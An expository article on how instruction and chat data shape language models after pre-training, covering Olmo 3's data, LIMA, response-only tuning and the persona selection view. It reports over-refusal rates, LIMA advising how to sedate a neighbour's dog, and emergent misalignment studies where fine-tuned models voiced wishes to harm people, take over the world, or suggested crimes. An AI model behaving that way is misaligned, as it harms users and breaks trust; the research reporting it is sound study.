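# What chat and instruction data add to a language model after pre-training

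## What chat data is and how it differs from a pre-training corpus

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes the probability of every possible next token. A token is a word, a part of a word or a punctuation mark. Developers train such a model in phases. In pre-training, by far the largest phase, the model learns to predict the next token in a broad collection of web pages, academic papers, computer code and other documents. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on a much smaller set of example conversations, in which each request comes with the response they want. Practitioners call these examples instruction data, chat-refinement data or chat data.

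Researchers disagree about how much chat data adds. Some think it teaches little more than a format for delivering what the model already knows. Others think it picks out one character from the many that a base model can imitate, and a third group thinks it teaches abilities the base model lacked. A fourth group argues that developers can teach much of an assistant's behaviour during pre-training itself. Chat data differs enormously from a pre-training corpus in size, authorship and content, but the training procedure is almost the same for both.

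### One loss, two kinds of text

Pre-training works by a penalty, the loss. For a document with tokens x₁ to x_T it is

L = − Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}), with the sum over all positions t.

At each position, the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next in the document. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, so it is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01. Training changes the network's weights in small steps that lower the sum of the losses over all positions. Nobody has to label anything, since the right answer at every position is the next token in the document.

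Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the usual first use of chat data, keeps the pre-training loss but changes which tokens are included in it. Manning's *Instruction Fine-tuning*, a textbook chapter, describes the standard method, prompt masking, in which the model receives the whole conversation as input but the loss is computed only on the assistant's words.

L = − Σ log p(token | prompt, earlier response tokens), with the sum over response tokens only.

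A language model takes in a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, so a chat template adds special tokens to mark where each turn begins and ends and which role it belongs to. The usual roles are the user, the assistant, and the "system", which provides background instructions before the conversation.

Suppose a user asks "What is the capital of Peru?" and the desired response is "Lima." In a simplified template, the row has 13 tokens: a marker that opens the user's turn, the seven tokens of the question (six words and a question mark), a marker that closes the turn, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, "Lima", the full stop and a final closing marker. In pre-training, every token after the first would count towards the loss, and the model would learn to write questions about Peru as well as to answer them. In SFT, only the last three count. If the model gives "Lima" a probability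 of 0.6, the full stop 0.5 and the closing marker 0.9, the loss is 0.51 + 0.69 + 0.11 = 1.31. The closing marker is important because the model learns to stop by predicting it. When the assistant is in use, the software adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn after the user's message, and the model continues from there until it produces the closing marker.

Masking keeps the question as an input but removes it as a target. The probability of "Lima" depends on the question, so a training step still changes the weights the network uses to process questions. But the model is no longer trained to write the user's part, so every token that counts towards the loss is in the assistant's voice, whereas a pre-training corpus trains the model on millions of voices.

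When a conversation has several replies, the developer must choose which ones to train on. Suppose the user goes on to ask about Chile and the assistant replies "Santiago". The developer can train on only the final reply and treat everything before it as context, or train on both replies and mask only the user's turns. Manning lists both options as common. If the model uses software tools, the transcript also contains text that neither the user nor the assistant wrote, and the developer must decide whether to train on that too. *WEAVE* (2026), a study of coding agents, trained only on what the assistant generated and left tool results, file contents and test output out of the loss.

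The special tokens of the chat template are often new to the base model, which can cause trouble. While developing Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025, *Olmo 3*) tested conversations with and without a full chat template in mid-training, the late part of pre-training. The model's score on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems, fell from 49.43 to 0 when the data included the special tokens, but only to 46.02 when the same template was written in ordinary text. The score fell to 0 mostly because the model emitted the special tokens in its answers, which broke the program that extracts answers for grading, and not because it had forgotten its arithmetic. The developers removed both the template and the special tokens from the mid-training data, separated the messages with blank lines, and kept the special tokens for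 SFT.

### The training of Olmo 3 in numbers

The largest developers do not publish their chat data, so Olmo 3 is one of the few capable families for which an outsider can set the two kinds of data side by side. It comes in two sizes, with 7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and in several variants. Olmo 3 Think writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly and is the closer match to an ordinary chat assistant. The smaller Instruct model went through these stages:

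| Stage | Material | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Web pages, academic PDFs, code, mathematics | 5.93 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | Selected web text, synthetic mathematics, code, questions and answers | 100 billion tokens |
| Long-context extension | Long documents, mixed with mid-training text | 50 billion tokens |
| Think SFT | 2,268,468 examples with written-out reasoning | 45.4 billion tokens |
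| Instruct SFT | 2,152,112 examples without it | 3.4 billion tokens |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of a better and a worse response | 259,922 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts with an automatic check or a model as judge | 171,950 prompts |

The Instruct SFT stage thus has about one token for every 1,700 in pre-training. The share that contributes to the loss is smaller still. According to *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which describes a sister model with nearly the same SFT set, the figure of 3.4 billion includes masked tokens such as the prompts, which contribute nothing to the loss. However, Instruct SFT starts from the Think SFT model, which had already been trained on 45.4 billion tokens of reasoning examples. Together the two SFT stages amount to about 0.8% of pre-training tokens. The gap in computing time is smaller, because post-training (everything after the base model) involves repeated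 runs with different settings. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, Ettinger and colleagues put the base model's training at about 47 days and post-training at about 9.

Olmo 3's proportions do not hold for every model. The instruct model in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) trained on about 47 billion SFT tokens in three passes over the data, roughly fourteen times the Olmo 3 Instruct figure. Fine-tuning for a narrow purpose can use far less data, and the coding agents in *WEAVE* trained on only 2,304 recorded work sessions. For general assistants, Manning gives a rule of thumb of around a million prompts, beyond which more examples bring diminishing returns.

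Published counts of the Olmo 3 preference data differ. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which reused the Instruct data to train other models, reports 270,000 preference pairs, along with 150,000 safety examples in the SFT set. The Olmo 3 developers' published list adds up to 259,922 pairs and 110,295 safety examples, and *Olmo Hybrid* gives the same number of pairs. Tice and colleagues may have rounded loosely or changed the mixture. For Olmo 3 itself, the developers' list is the better source. For the 7-billion-parameter Think model, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports about 200,000 pairs, but the Olmo 3 developers report 150,000 and give the larger number only for the 32-billion-parameter version.

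### What the Instruct examples contain

The word "chat" suggests conversation, but conversation is a minor part of the set. Grouped by kind, with shares worked out from the developers' list, the 2,152,112 examples break down as follows:

| Kind of example | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles and reasoning tasks with checkable answers | 470,454 | 21.9% |
| Code | 328,614 | 15.3% |
| General chat (WildChat 302,406; OpenAssistant 7,132) | 309,538 | 14.4% |
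| Mathematics | 269,937 | 12.5% |
| Tool use | 227,579 | 10.6% |
| Instructions with exact constraints | 136,833 | 6.4% |
| Safety | 110,295 | 5.1% |
| Science | 103,825 | 4.8% |
| Multilingual | 99,987 | 4.6% |
| FLAN (older academic tasks) | 89,981 | 4.2% |
| Work with tables | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Hard-coded | 69 | 0.003% |

Mathematics, code and puzzles make up almost exactly half of the data. WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with a chatbot, is the largest source of everyday requests, at 14%. The safety examples come from three collections. The smallest is CoCoNot, which has 10,957 examples of requests that a model should not simply comply with, or 0.5% of the data. The 69 hard-coded examples are probably fixed answers about what the model is and who made it, since the Think set has 290 "identity prompts" in the corresponding place.

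These counts of examples are a poor measure of weight in training because each response token adds a term to the loss. A long computer program therefore has more weight than a one-line refusal.

### How the two kinds of data differ

Three quarters of Olmo 3's pre-training tokens are web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Another 13.6% are academic PDFs and 6.9% are program code, while Wikipedia and Wikibooks account for 0.04%. Most of the people who wrote this material were writing for other people, whereas somebody made or chose each chat example to change a model's behaviour. Another model usually does the writing in chat data. Even in WildChat, where people wrote the requests, the replies came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the developers replaced completions from those older models with new ones from GPT-4.1. Most of the tool-use examples are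 entirely synthetic, with models playing the user, the assistant and the tools.

Pre-training data is also selected differently from chat data. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents. They removed 84.6% of them using rules about length, symbols, spam, adult content and language, then removed duplicates, which cut the remaining 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. Because that was still too many for people to read, they used a small classifier to score the pages for quality. The classifier was itself trained partly on chat data. Its positive examples included WildChat and another collection of chatbot conversations, while its negative examples were ordinary web text. A page's resemblance to helpful answers therefore already influences whether a base model is trained on it.

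Checking individual responses is practical with chat data. The developers ran generated programs against test cases and verified that responses to constrained instructions met the constraints. To choose the mixture, they added examples from one category at a time to a common set of 100,000 examples, trained a model on each combination and compared the scores. They also put a list of informal questions to candidate checkpoints (saved copies of the model in training), which they call a "vibe test".

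Both the pre-training corpus and the chat data repeat some material deliberately. After removing accidental duplicates from the web text, the developers put back copies of the best pages, up to seven of each, and dropped the worst pages. Judging by the sizes of the pool and the final mixture, program code appears about three times in the mixture and mathematical web pages more than four times. The SFT sets are small enough for the model to train on them twice. The Think set also repeats many prompts, up to 16 times, each time with a different response, which pre-training corpora seldom do.

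The developers' filtering choices show most clearly what each kind of data is for. They kept question-and-answer sets and conversations out of the main pre-training corpus and added them in mid-training. Such data is too scarce to matter among trillions of tokens, and it affects test scores so much that it would have made the other sources hard to judge. They also removed academic PDFs containing sensitive personal information, about 5% of those that remained at that point. The filters on chat data mostly serve to shape the eventual assistant. They removed responses that break off or repeat themselves, mentions of other AI developers, statements about knowledge cut-off dates, requests for images that Olmo cannot make, and surplus plain greetings. Some of this filtering is needed because a model that learns from another model's answers can also learn to introduce itself by that model's name.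 Ettinger and colleagues remark that preventing this takes a meaningful amount of work. The resulting corpus, unlike the web, contains hardly any incompetent answers.

### Where chat data comes from

Chat data comes from three sources: people who write examples for the purpose, the logs of real users, and other models. Until about 2020, most language-processing systems had a separate output component for each task, such as translation or sentiment analysis. Researchers then began to treat every task as text in, text out. For FLAN, in 2021, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google phrased more than 60 existing academic datasets as plain-language instructions and trained a model on them. The model did better on kinds of task it had not met in training, and part of a later version of FLAN is still in the Olmo 3 mixture. However, most users do not ask for academic tasks. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI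 presented in 2022, about 40 contractors wrote or ranked responses, and the supervised fine-tuning set contained some 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. Writing examples by hand is slow and expensive. Self-Instruct, by Yizhong Wang and colleagues at the end of 2022, largely avoided it by using the language model GPT-3 to produce tens of thousands of new instructions and responses from 175 human-written tasks. Meanwhile, public services such as ChatGPT produced records of what people really ask. Manning notes that today's large sets are mostly synthetic, though many start from human requests.

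This history makes it harder to estimate what chat data adds, because a small hand-written set can only demonstrate how to respond, while two million responses from a stronger model might also transfer some of that model's abilities.

### Preference tuning and the problem of comparison

SFT shows a model one response and makes it more probable. Preference tuning shows it two, a chosen and a rejected one, and trains it to widen the gap between them. Olmo 3 uses a form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which compares the model in training with a frozen copy of itself from the start of the stage. For each response, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the current model and its probability under the frozen copy, and divide by the number of tokens. Call the result r. The loss for one pair is

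L = − log σ(β (r_chosen − r_rejected)),

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly a given difference counts; Olmo 3 uses 5. At the start the two models are identical, both values of r are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Once r has risen to 0.1 for the chosen response and fallen to −0.1 for the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. The quality of the contrast can matter more than the quality of the chosen response. When Ettinger and colleagues continued SFT of the Think model on reasoning by Qwen3 32B, a model from another developer, the Think model got worse. The same kind of response helped once it came paired with a poor one from a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

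Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes several responses to each prompt, a program or a judging model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This requires only a prompt and a way to score responses, not an example response.

A finished chat model has been through all of these stages, and each one changes it. Olmo 3 Instruct 7B scored 65.1 after SFT, 79.6 after preference tuning and 87.3 after reinforcement learning on MATH, a set of competition problems. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the quality of answers to open requests, its scores were 21.8, 43.3 and 40.9. On PopQA, which asks about obscure facts, its score rose from 16.5 to 20.7 and then fell to 14.1. Attributing the whole difference between the base model and the finished one to the SFT examples would therefore credit them with 22 points on MATH and nearly half of the AlpacaEval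 score that came from later stages. Karouzos and colleagues measured how varied the answers of 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints were and found that, in the Instruct line, part of the change in variety came with SFT and part with preference tuning.

Comparing the base model with the SFT checkpoint is better but has its own problems. Olmo 3 Instruct goes through two rounds of SFT between those points, and an intermediate version averaged 47.8 on a group of benchmarks with the Think round and 44.5 without it. The base model had also seen instructions before SFT, since instruction-style text made up about 6% of its mid-training. When the Olmo 3 developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, simple plain-text prompts worked much better than the usual post-training templates, so testing a base model with a chat template partly measures its unfamiliarity with the template.

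The cleanest evidence on SFT data comes from experiments that hold the starting model fixed and change only the examples. The Olmo 3 developers ran such tests on the previous generation, OLMo 2. Trained on a shared set of 100,000 examples, the model scored 6.6 on MATH. Adding mathematics examples raised this to 14.2. Adding WildChat conversations instead barely changed the MATH score (6.9) but raised AlpacaEval from 5.8 to 19.2. The control is imperfect because the additions also made the training sets larger, but no later training stage can account for the result.

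### Looking inside: activations, directions and probes

Scores measure what a model writes, but several of the disputes about chat data concern what it computes beforehand. At every layer and token position, the network produces a list of numbers called the activation. A real model's list has hundreds or thousands of entries, but suppose it had two, so that each activation is a point on a plane. "Lima is in Peru" gives (1, 4) and "Lima is in Chile" gives (0, 3). On another subject, a true sentence gives (4, 1) and a false one (3, 0). No cut-off on either number alone separates true from false, because one true sentence has a 1 where a false one has a 3. The sum of the two numbers does separate them, since it is 5 for both true sentences and 3 for both false ones. Truth therefore varies along the diagonal that runs up and to the right, and such a line is called a direction. The subject varies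 along the other diagonal, which leaves the sum unchanged. A probe is a simple classifier that learns a rule of this kind from labelled examples, here "true if the sum exceeds 4", and is then tested on sentences that were not among them. Researchers can also search for directions without labels by decomposing many activations into recurring components. A component that a person can interpret is called a feature. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers shift an activation along the direction, or erase the direction, and see whether the output changes.

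## The view that chat data teaches format and pre-training supplies the rest

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that chat data teaches a model little more than a format. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Alignment here means all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. If the hypothesis is right, chat data makes a base model more likely to continue a question with an answer, and pre-training has already supplied the facts and skills the answer needs. A small set of examples should then be enough, and they built a model to test the hypothesis.

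### The LIMA experiment

LIMA is a version of Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples with no preference tuning or reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 Instruct used about 2,000 times as many examples. Four hundred of LIMA's examples came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from a collection of academic tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200. They wanted varied prompts and uniform responses, so they dropped Stack Exchange answers that were short, very long or in the first person.

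They then compared LIMA with the leading assistants of April 2023 on 300 new prompts. For each prompt, crowd workers chose the better of two responses or declared a tie. The workers rated LIMA's response as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 (they preferred GPT-4's in the other 57%), 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning. LIMA also did better than the same base model trained on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written examples. The researchers graded 50 of LIMA's responses themselves and rated 25 excellent, 19 adequate and 6 failures.

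In further tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, training on sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the grades ChatGPT gave the responses. Filtering the examples for quality raised the grades by half a point on a six-point scale.

Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 training examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It was most likely to respond unsafely when the intent was implicit. For example, when a user described a plan to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended a sedative and explained how to give it. The test did not include a model trained without the 13 examples, so it is unclear how much they contributed to the 80%.

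### Replacing fine-tuning with a prompt

If the base model already has what it needs, it should be possible to get an assistant out of it without further training. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tried this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, but first they measured how far chat models depart from their base models. They had the chat version of Llama-2-7B answer 1,000 instructions, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the instruction and the response so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token.

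The base model ranked the chat model's chosen token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Across three pairs of base and chat models, only 5–7% of tokens fell outside the top three. Two of the three chat models were trained with SFT alone. Rankings changed most for words such as "However", "Here", "Thank" and "cannot", and mostly stayed the same for words that carried the facts of an answer.

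These percentages overstate how similarly the two models behave in use, because the base model is given the chat model's response up to each token it predicts. Given a response that begins "Thank you for asking! The", a base model will also go on to answer, but in use it would have to produce that opening itself. If the models agreed independently at each position with a probability of 77.7%, they would agree on ten tokens in a row only 8% of the time. Lin and colleagues also found that the models differ most near the start of a response, where a single word can determine whether the model answers or refuses.

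Their substitute for fine-tuning, URIAL, is a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens. It contains a description of a helpful and harmless assistant and three example exchanges in the style of ChatGPT. One of the three shows how to turn down a request for help with violence and offer better advice. OpenAI's models graded responses to 1,000 instructions from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety, with these averages:

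| Base model | Plain question-and-answer template | URIAL prompt | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The URIAL prompt beat the developers' own fine-tuning on the two stronger base models. However, all the open models were weak at code and mathematics, with or without fine-tuning, and Lin and colleagues say fine-tuning may still be necessary for those tasks and for agents. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) compared URIAL with official instruct models on a different test, MT-Bench, which uses two-turn conversations. URIAL was competitive on the first turn but matched the official model only for Llama-2-70B and the first version of Mistral-7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. On the second turn it did much worse than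 fine-tuning, possibly because the prompt has no multi-turn example.

### Training on responses without instructions

A prompt with worked examples still shows the model how requests and responses go together, though some earlier work suggested that even this link matters less than it seems. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) altered academic instruction data by reducing the task descriptions to the permitted form of the output, or by pairing the inputs in the examples with wrong outputs. Models trained on the altered data did about as well as models trained on the originals. On classification tasks, a model tuned on a small amount of instruction data scored 43%, compared with 42.6% for a random baseline and 30% for the model before tuning. Much of the gain could therefore come from learning which answers are allowed. But classification tasks have only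 a handful of possible answers, unlike open requests.

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, on the LIMA responses with an empty string in place of each instruction. They compared each model's answers to open requests with those of the same base model fine-tuned on the complete instruction-response pairs, using AlpacaEval with a correction for the judge's preference for longer answers. The response-only models won 43.3% and 43.7% of comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality, while the base models without fine-tuning won 2.4% and 4.7%. Some responses begin by restating the request, which could teach the model the link between instruction and response, but removing most of these restatements from the training set left the OLMo result almost unchanged.

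A model trained on responses alone can learn to answer requests, even though it sees none in training. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that this is because the base model already ranks the right response to an instruction above other assistant-like responses, but ranks other kinds of text higher still. Suppose that after "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" a base model gives a probability of 0.01 to a second request for a recipe, 0.0001 to a tiramisu recipe and 0.0000001 to a short life of Napoleon. Training on responses makes everything that reads like an assistant's answer more probable, say by a factor of 1,000. Before rescaling, the recipe is now at 0.1, the second request is still at 0.01 and the life of Napoleon is at 0.0001, so the model writes the recipe. To check the premise, the researchers compared the probability that models gave to an instruction's own response with the probability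 they gave to a response from another example. Base Llama-2-7B gave the right response the higher probability 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version did so 77.4% of the time. For OLMo-7B the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%.

Even the assistant-like responses turned out to be unnecessary. Hewitt and colleagues also trained the models on pairs from a single narrow task and gave them the same general requests. The table shows these models' win rates against the model trained on the complete LIMA pairs.

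| Training | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| 1,000 school mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| 571 poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| 1,000 recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 374 short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only to write poems from their titles explained in ordinary prose how the US states got their names. The model trained on mathematics did so too, though it ended its responses to most requests with four hash signs and a number, as in its training set. The exception was the model trained on chess, which replied to nearly everything with a list of moves. Hewitt and colleagues speculate that this is partly because chess games open in so few ways.

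Hewitt and colleagues also got some instruction following out of Llama-2-7B without further training, by adjusting its probabilities with three hand-written rules. One rule gradually raises the probability of ending the response, another penalises words already used, and the third changes the probability of 15 fixed tokens by constant amounts. The adjusted model won 24.4% of comparisons, and dropping any one rule cut this to between 10% and 16%. The answers were coherent, but the researchers concede that only one of the three they print is really good. They had also tuned the rules by hand on requests similar to those in the test, so they supplied some of the information that usually comes from fine-tuning.

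### Refusals without the requests

In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) independently ran the response-only experiment on newer base models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3, and Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The responses came from Alpaca, LIMA and Dolly, the last of which is a set of 15,000 examples written by people. Three students rated the models' answers to 805 instructions. They judged 87% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers acceptable after response-only training on the LIMA data and 93% after training on its instruction-response pairs, compared with about 5% for the base model.

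In direct comparisons, the students usually declared a tie. For the same model and data, they preferred the version trained on pairs in 13% of cases and the response-only version in 5%. GPT-4, which had to pick a winner, preferred the response-only version 40% of the time. When An and colleagues read the cases that the response-only models lost, they found that the other model had often chosen a format better suited to the request. In these experiments, then, training on pairs taught the model, among other things, which format suits which request.

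They also tested refusals by adding up to 500 of them to 1,000 ordinary responses. Each refusal declined a request and gave the reason, for instance that the assistant cannot help with violence towards animals. The response-only models were trained on these refusals without the requests they answered. The table below shows average refusal rates on four sets of unsafe requests, with 500 refusals added to LIMA responses. The last two columns show over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model declined because they resemble harmful ones.

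| Base model | Unsafe, responses only | Unsafe, pairs | Harmless, responses only | Harmless, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 77% | 29% | 13% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 41% | 69% | 4% | 9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 35% | 69% | 18% | 14% |

Without the added refusals, the response-only models had refused 24–38% of the unsafe requests. A refusal that names its reason is more probable after a request it fits, so the mechanism may be the same as for recipes. But An and colleagues' conclusion that refusal rates approach those of paired training holds for only the first two models. One of those two, the response-only Llama-3.1-8B, also refused more than twice as many harmless requests as the version trained on pairs. Seeing the requests during training evidently helps a model distinguish unsafe requests from harmless ones.

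### From "little data suffices" to "little is added"

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) restates the hypothesis in terms of the length of computer programs and sorts the evidence for it into three kinds. A developer can adapt a base model with few examples, by changing few parameters, or with a prompt that changes no parameters. In each case, the argument is that the developer had to supply little, so the model gained little.

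This argument is sound for facts. LIMA's training set had about 750,000 tokens, too few to contain the cookery, history and science that its answers draw on. An and colleagues' benchmark results also support it. They tested 24 fine-tuned models on knowledge, common sense and reasoning, and every one had a lower average score than its base model, by 2 to 8 points. Fine-tuning made those models better assistants without improving their performance on such questions. However, none of the three datasets was designed to teach mathematics, and mathematics examples did raise OLMo 2's MATH score.

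The argument is much weaker for behaviour, because a small dataset can change behaviour a lot. LIMA was first fine-tuned without any multi-turn conversations, and it failed in 15 of 42 turns. After the researchers added 30 multi-turn conversations and repeated the fine-tuning, it failed in 1 of 46. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the model already had the ability. They may well be right, but the change was large for a user, and it came from 3% more data. The number of examples measures how little data a developer needs to specify a behaviour, not how much the model's later behaviour depends on that specification.

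LIMA's success with 1,000 examples does not show that the 2 million examples used to train Olmo 3 Instruct teach only format. The comparisons with "full" instruction tuning have a similar limit. Hewitt and colleagues' 43% win rate is against a model trained on about 1,000 pairs, fewer than any commercial assistant has been trained on.

Most of this evidence also consists of preferences between responses to open-ended requests, and those preferences depend heavily on style. The OLMo 2 tests with WildChat showed that a model's responses can become more preferred without the model becoming more capable. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tries to separate the two effects. It isolates the superficial part of what a model gained in alignment, adds only that part to the base model, and compares the result with the fully aligned model on mathematics, safety,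 toxicity and truthfulness. The superficial part accounted for a significant portion of the gain, but not all of it. Its contribution was especially large in safety and in avoiding toxic language.

Token counts also don't show how hard it is to choose which tokens to change. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, yet working out which 5% to change, and how, could be very complicated. Their three rules suggest that crude instruction following doesn't need anything complicated, but 24.4% is well below parity.

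*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary SFT leaves the probabilities of the training responses, given their prompts, largely unchanged from the base model. This fits the hypothesis, although an average over a whole response can hide large changes in a few important tokens. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) found that post-training had altered all but 2 of the 339 blocks of weights in Qwen2.5-7B and all 291 in Llama-3.1-8B. But the changes were small, about 4.5% of the size of the original weights on average in the Llama model. Ordinary training adjusts nearly every weight a little regardless of what the model is learning, so the number of altered weights is poor evidence for or against the hypothesis.

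### Reasoning and newer base models

More recent work has applied Lin and colleagues' method to models trained to reason. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeats their measurement on reasoning and mathematics problems, once after SFT and once after reinforcement learning. SFT shifted more tokens than reinforcement learning did, and many of them had to do with formatting and description. The paper concludes, less optimistically than Lin and colleagues, that a model that learns so much of the surface of its training examples may do worse when a problem is worded differently. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) makes a similar comparison for reinforcement learning on models of up to 24 billion parameters. The shifts are few but important, so a low count need not mean a trivial change. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the gap between base and chat models lies in a small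 set of stylistic tokens, but argues that the ability to reason may not be as superficial.

Strong base models are also getting harder to test cleanly, because their training may already include instruction data. Hewitt and colleagues could not be sure that Llama-2-7B's pre-training was free of deliberately added instruction data, so they included the weaker OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately added any. An and colleagues repeated their main test on OLMo-7B for the same reason. If 1,000 examples were enough to turn Olmo 3's base model into an assistant, that would be partly due to the roughly 6 billion tokens of instruction-style text in its mid-training.

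## The view that chat data selects and refines a character

In a pre-training corpus, some questions are followed by helpful answers and others by sarcastic, careless or hostile ones. These exchanges share a format, so learning the format does not determine what kind of writer the model will imitate. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that the main effect of post-training is to determine that character.

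The three work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and they credit the basic idea to many earlier writers. To predict text well, a base model has to predict what different people would say, such as a politician's next sentence, a forum user's reply, or a liar's excuse in a novel. It therefore learns to simulate many characters, or personas, including fictional robots. A chat transcript is then a script with parts for the user and "the Assistant", and the model writes the Assistant's lines. Marks and colleagues hold that post-training keeps this arrangement and refines the model's picture of the Assistant, and that the Assistant's traits then account for most of what users see. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, adds that the refinement happens roughly within the range of characters the model has already learned.

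This view covers all of post-training, not just SFT. Like the superficial alignment hypothesis, it holds that most abilities come from pre-training, but it adds that examples that change the model's picture of the Assistant can also change the model's behaviour on subjects that don't appear in those examples.

### A chat example as evidence

Take a training example with request x and response y. According to Marks and colleagues, the question to ask is what sort of character would say y in reply to x, because training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character. They compare this to Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. For two candidate characters, A and B, the rule is

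new odds of A to B = old odds × P(y | x, A) / P(y | x, B).

Suppose the Assistant can only be a careful programmer or a saboteur, and the model starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the careful programmer. (All the numbers here are invented.) In one training example, a user asks for a function that saves uploaded files, and the response is code with a hidden security hole and no warning. The careful programmer would write this with probability 0.001, by oversight, and the saboteur with probability 0.05. The saboteur is 50 times as likely to write it, so the odds move from 99:1 to 99:50, and the probability that the Assistant is a saboteur rises from 1% to 34%. A second, independent example of the same kind raises it to 96%. Saboteurs also lie and give dangerous advice, so the Assistant becomes more likely to do both, although neither example contained lies or dangerous advice.

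If the user had instead asked for code with a security hole to show to a class, each character would write it with probability 0.05. The ratio would be 1, so the odds would stay at 99:1.

The SFT loss does not refer to characters. Before training, the probability of the insecure response to the first request is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 0.0015. Training can raise it by increasing the weight on the saboteur, or by giving the careful programmer a habit of writing insecure code while leaving the rest of that character unchanged. The persona selection model is the hypothesis that the first happens. Marks and colleagues do not take the arithmetic literally, and they think the strict version, in which fine-tuning only updates the weights on characters, is somewhat too strong for the evidence. A literal update on thousands of insecure programs would leave no doubt that the character is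 the saboteur, but the models in the experiments below misbehave only some of the time.

### Emergent misalignment

The main evidence comes from an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned chat models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a response that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. When asked about unrelated subjects, the models sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to the summary of the results in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and fine-tuning on secure code did not produce it. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that it was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team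 had picked because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Training on wrong answers about subjects other than code can also cause misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o write 6,000 requests in each of eight other domains, such as health, law and car maintenance, along with wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any of these sets produced more misalignment than insecure code did. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on the reasoning model o3-mini. Because this training provided no example responses, o3-mini cannot have copied its misalignment from them.

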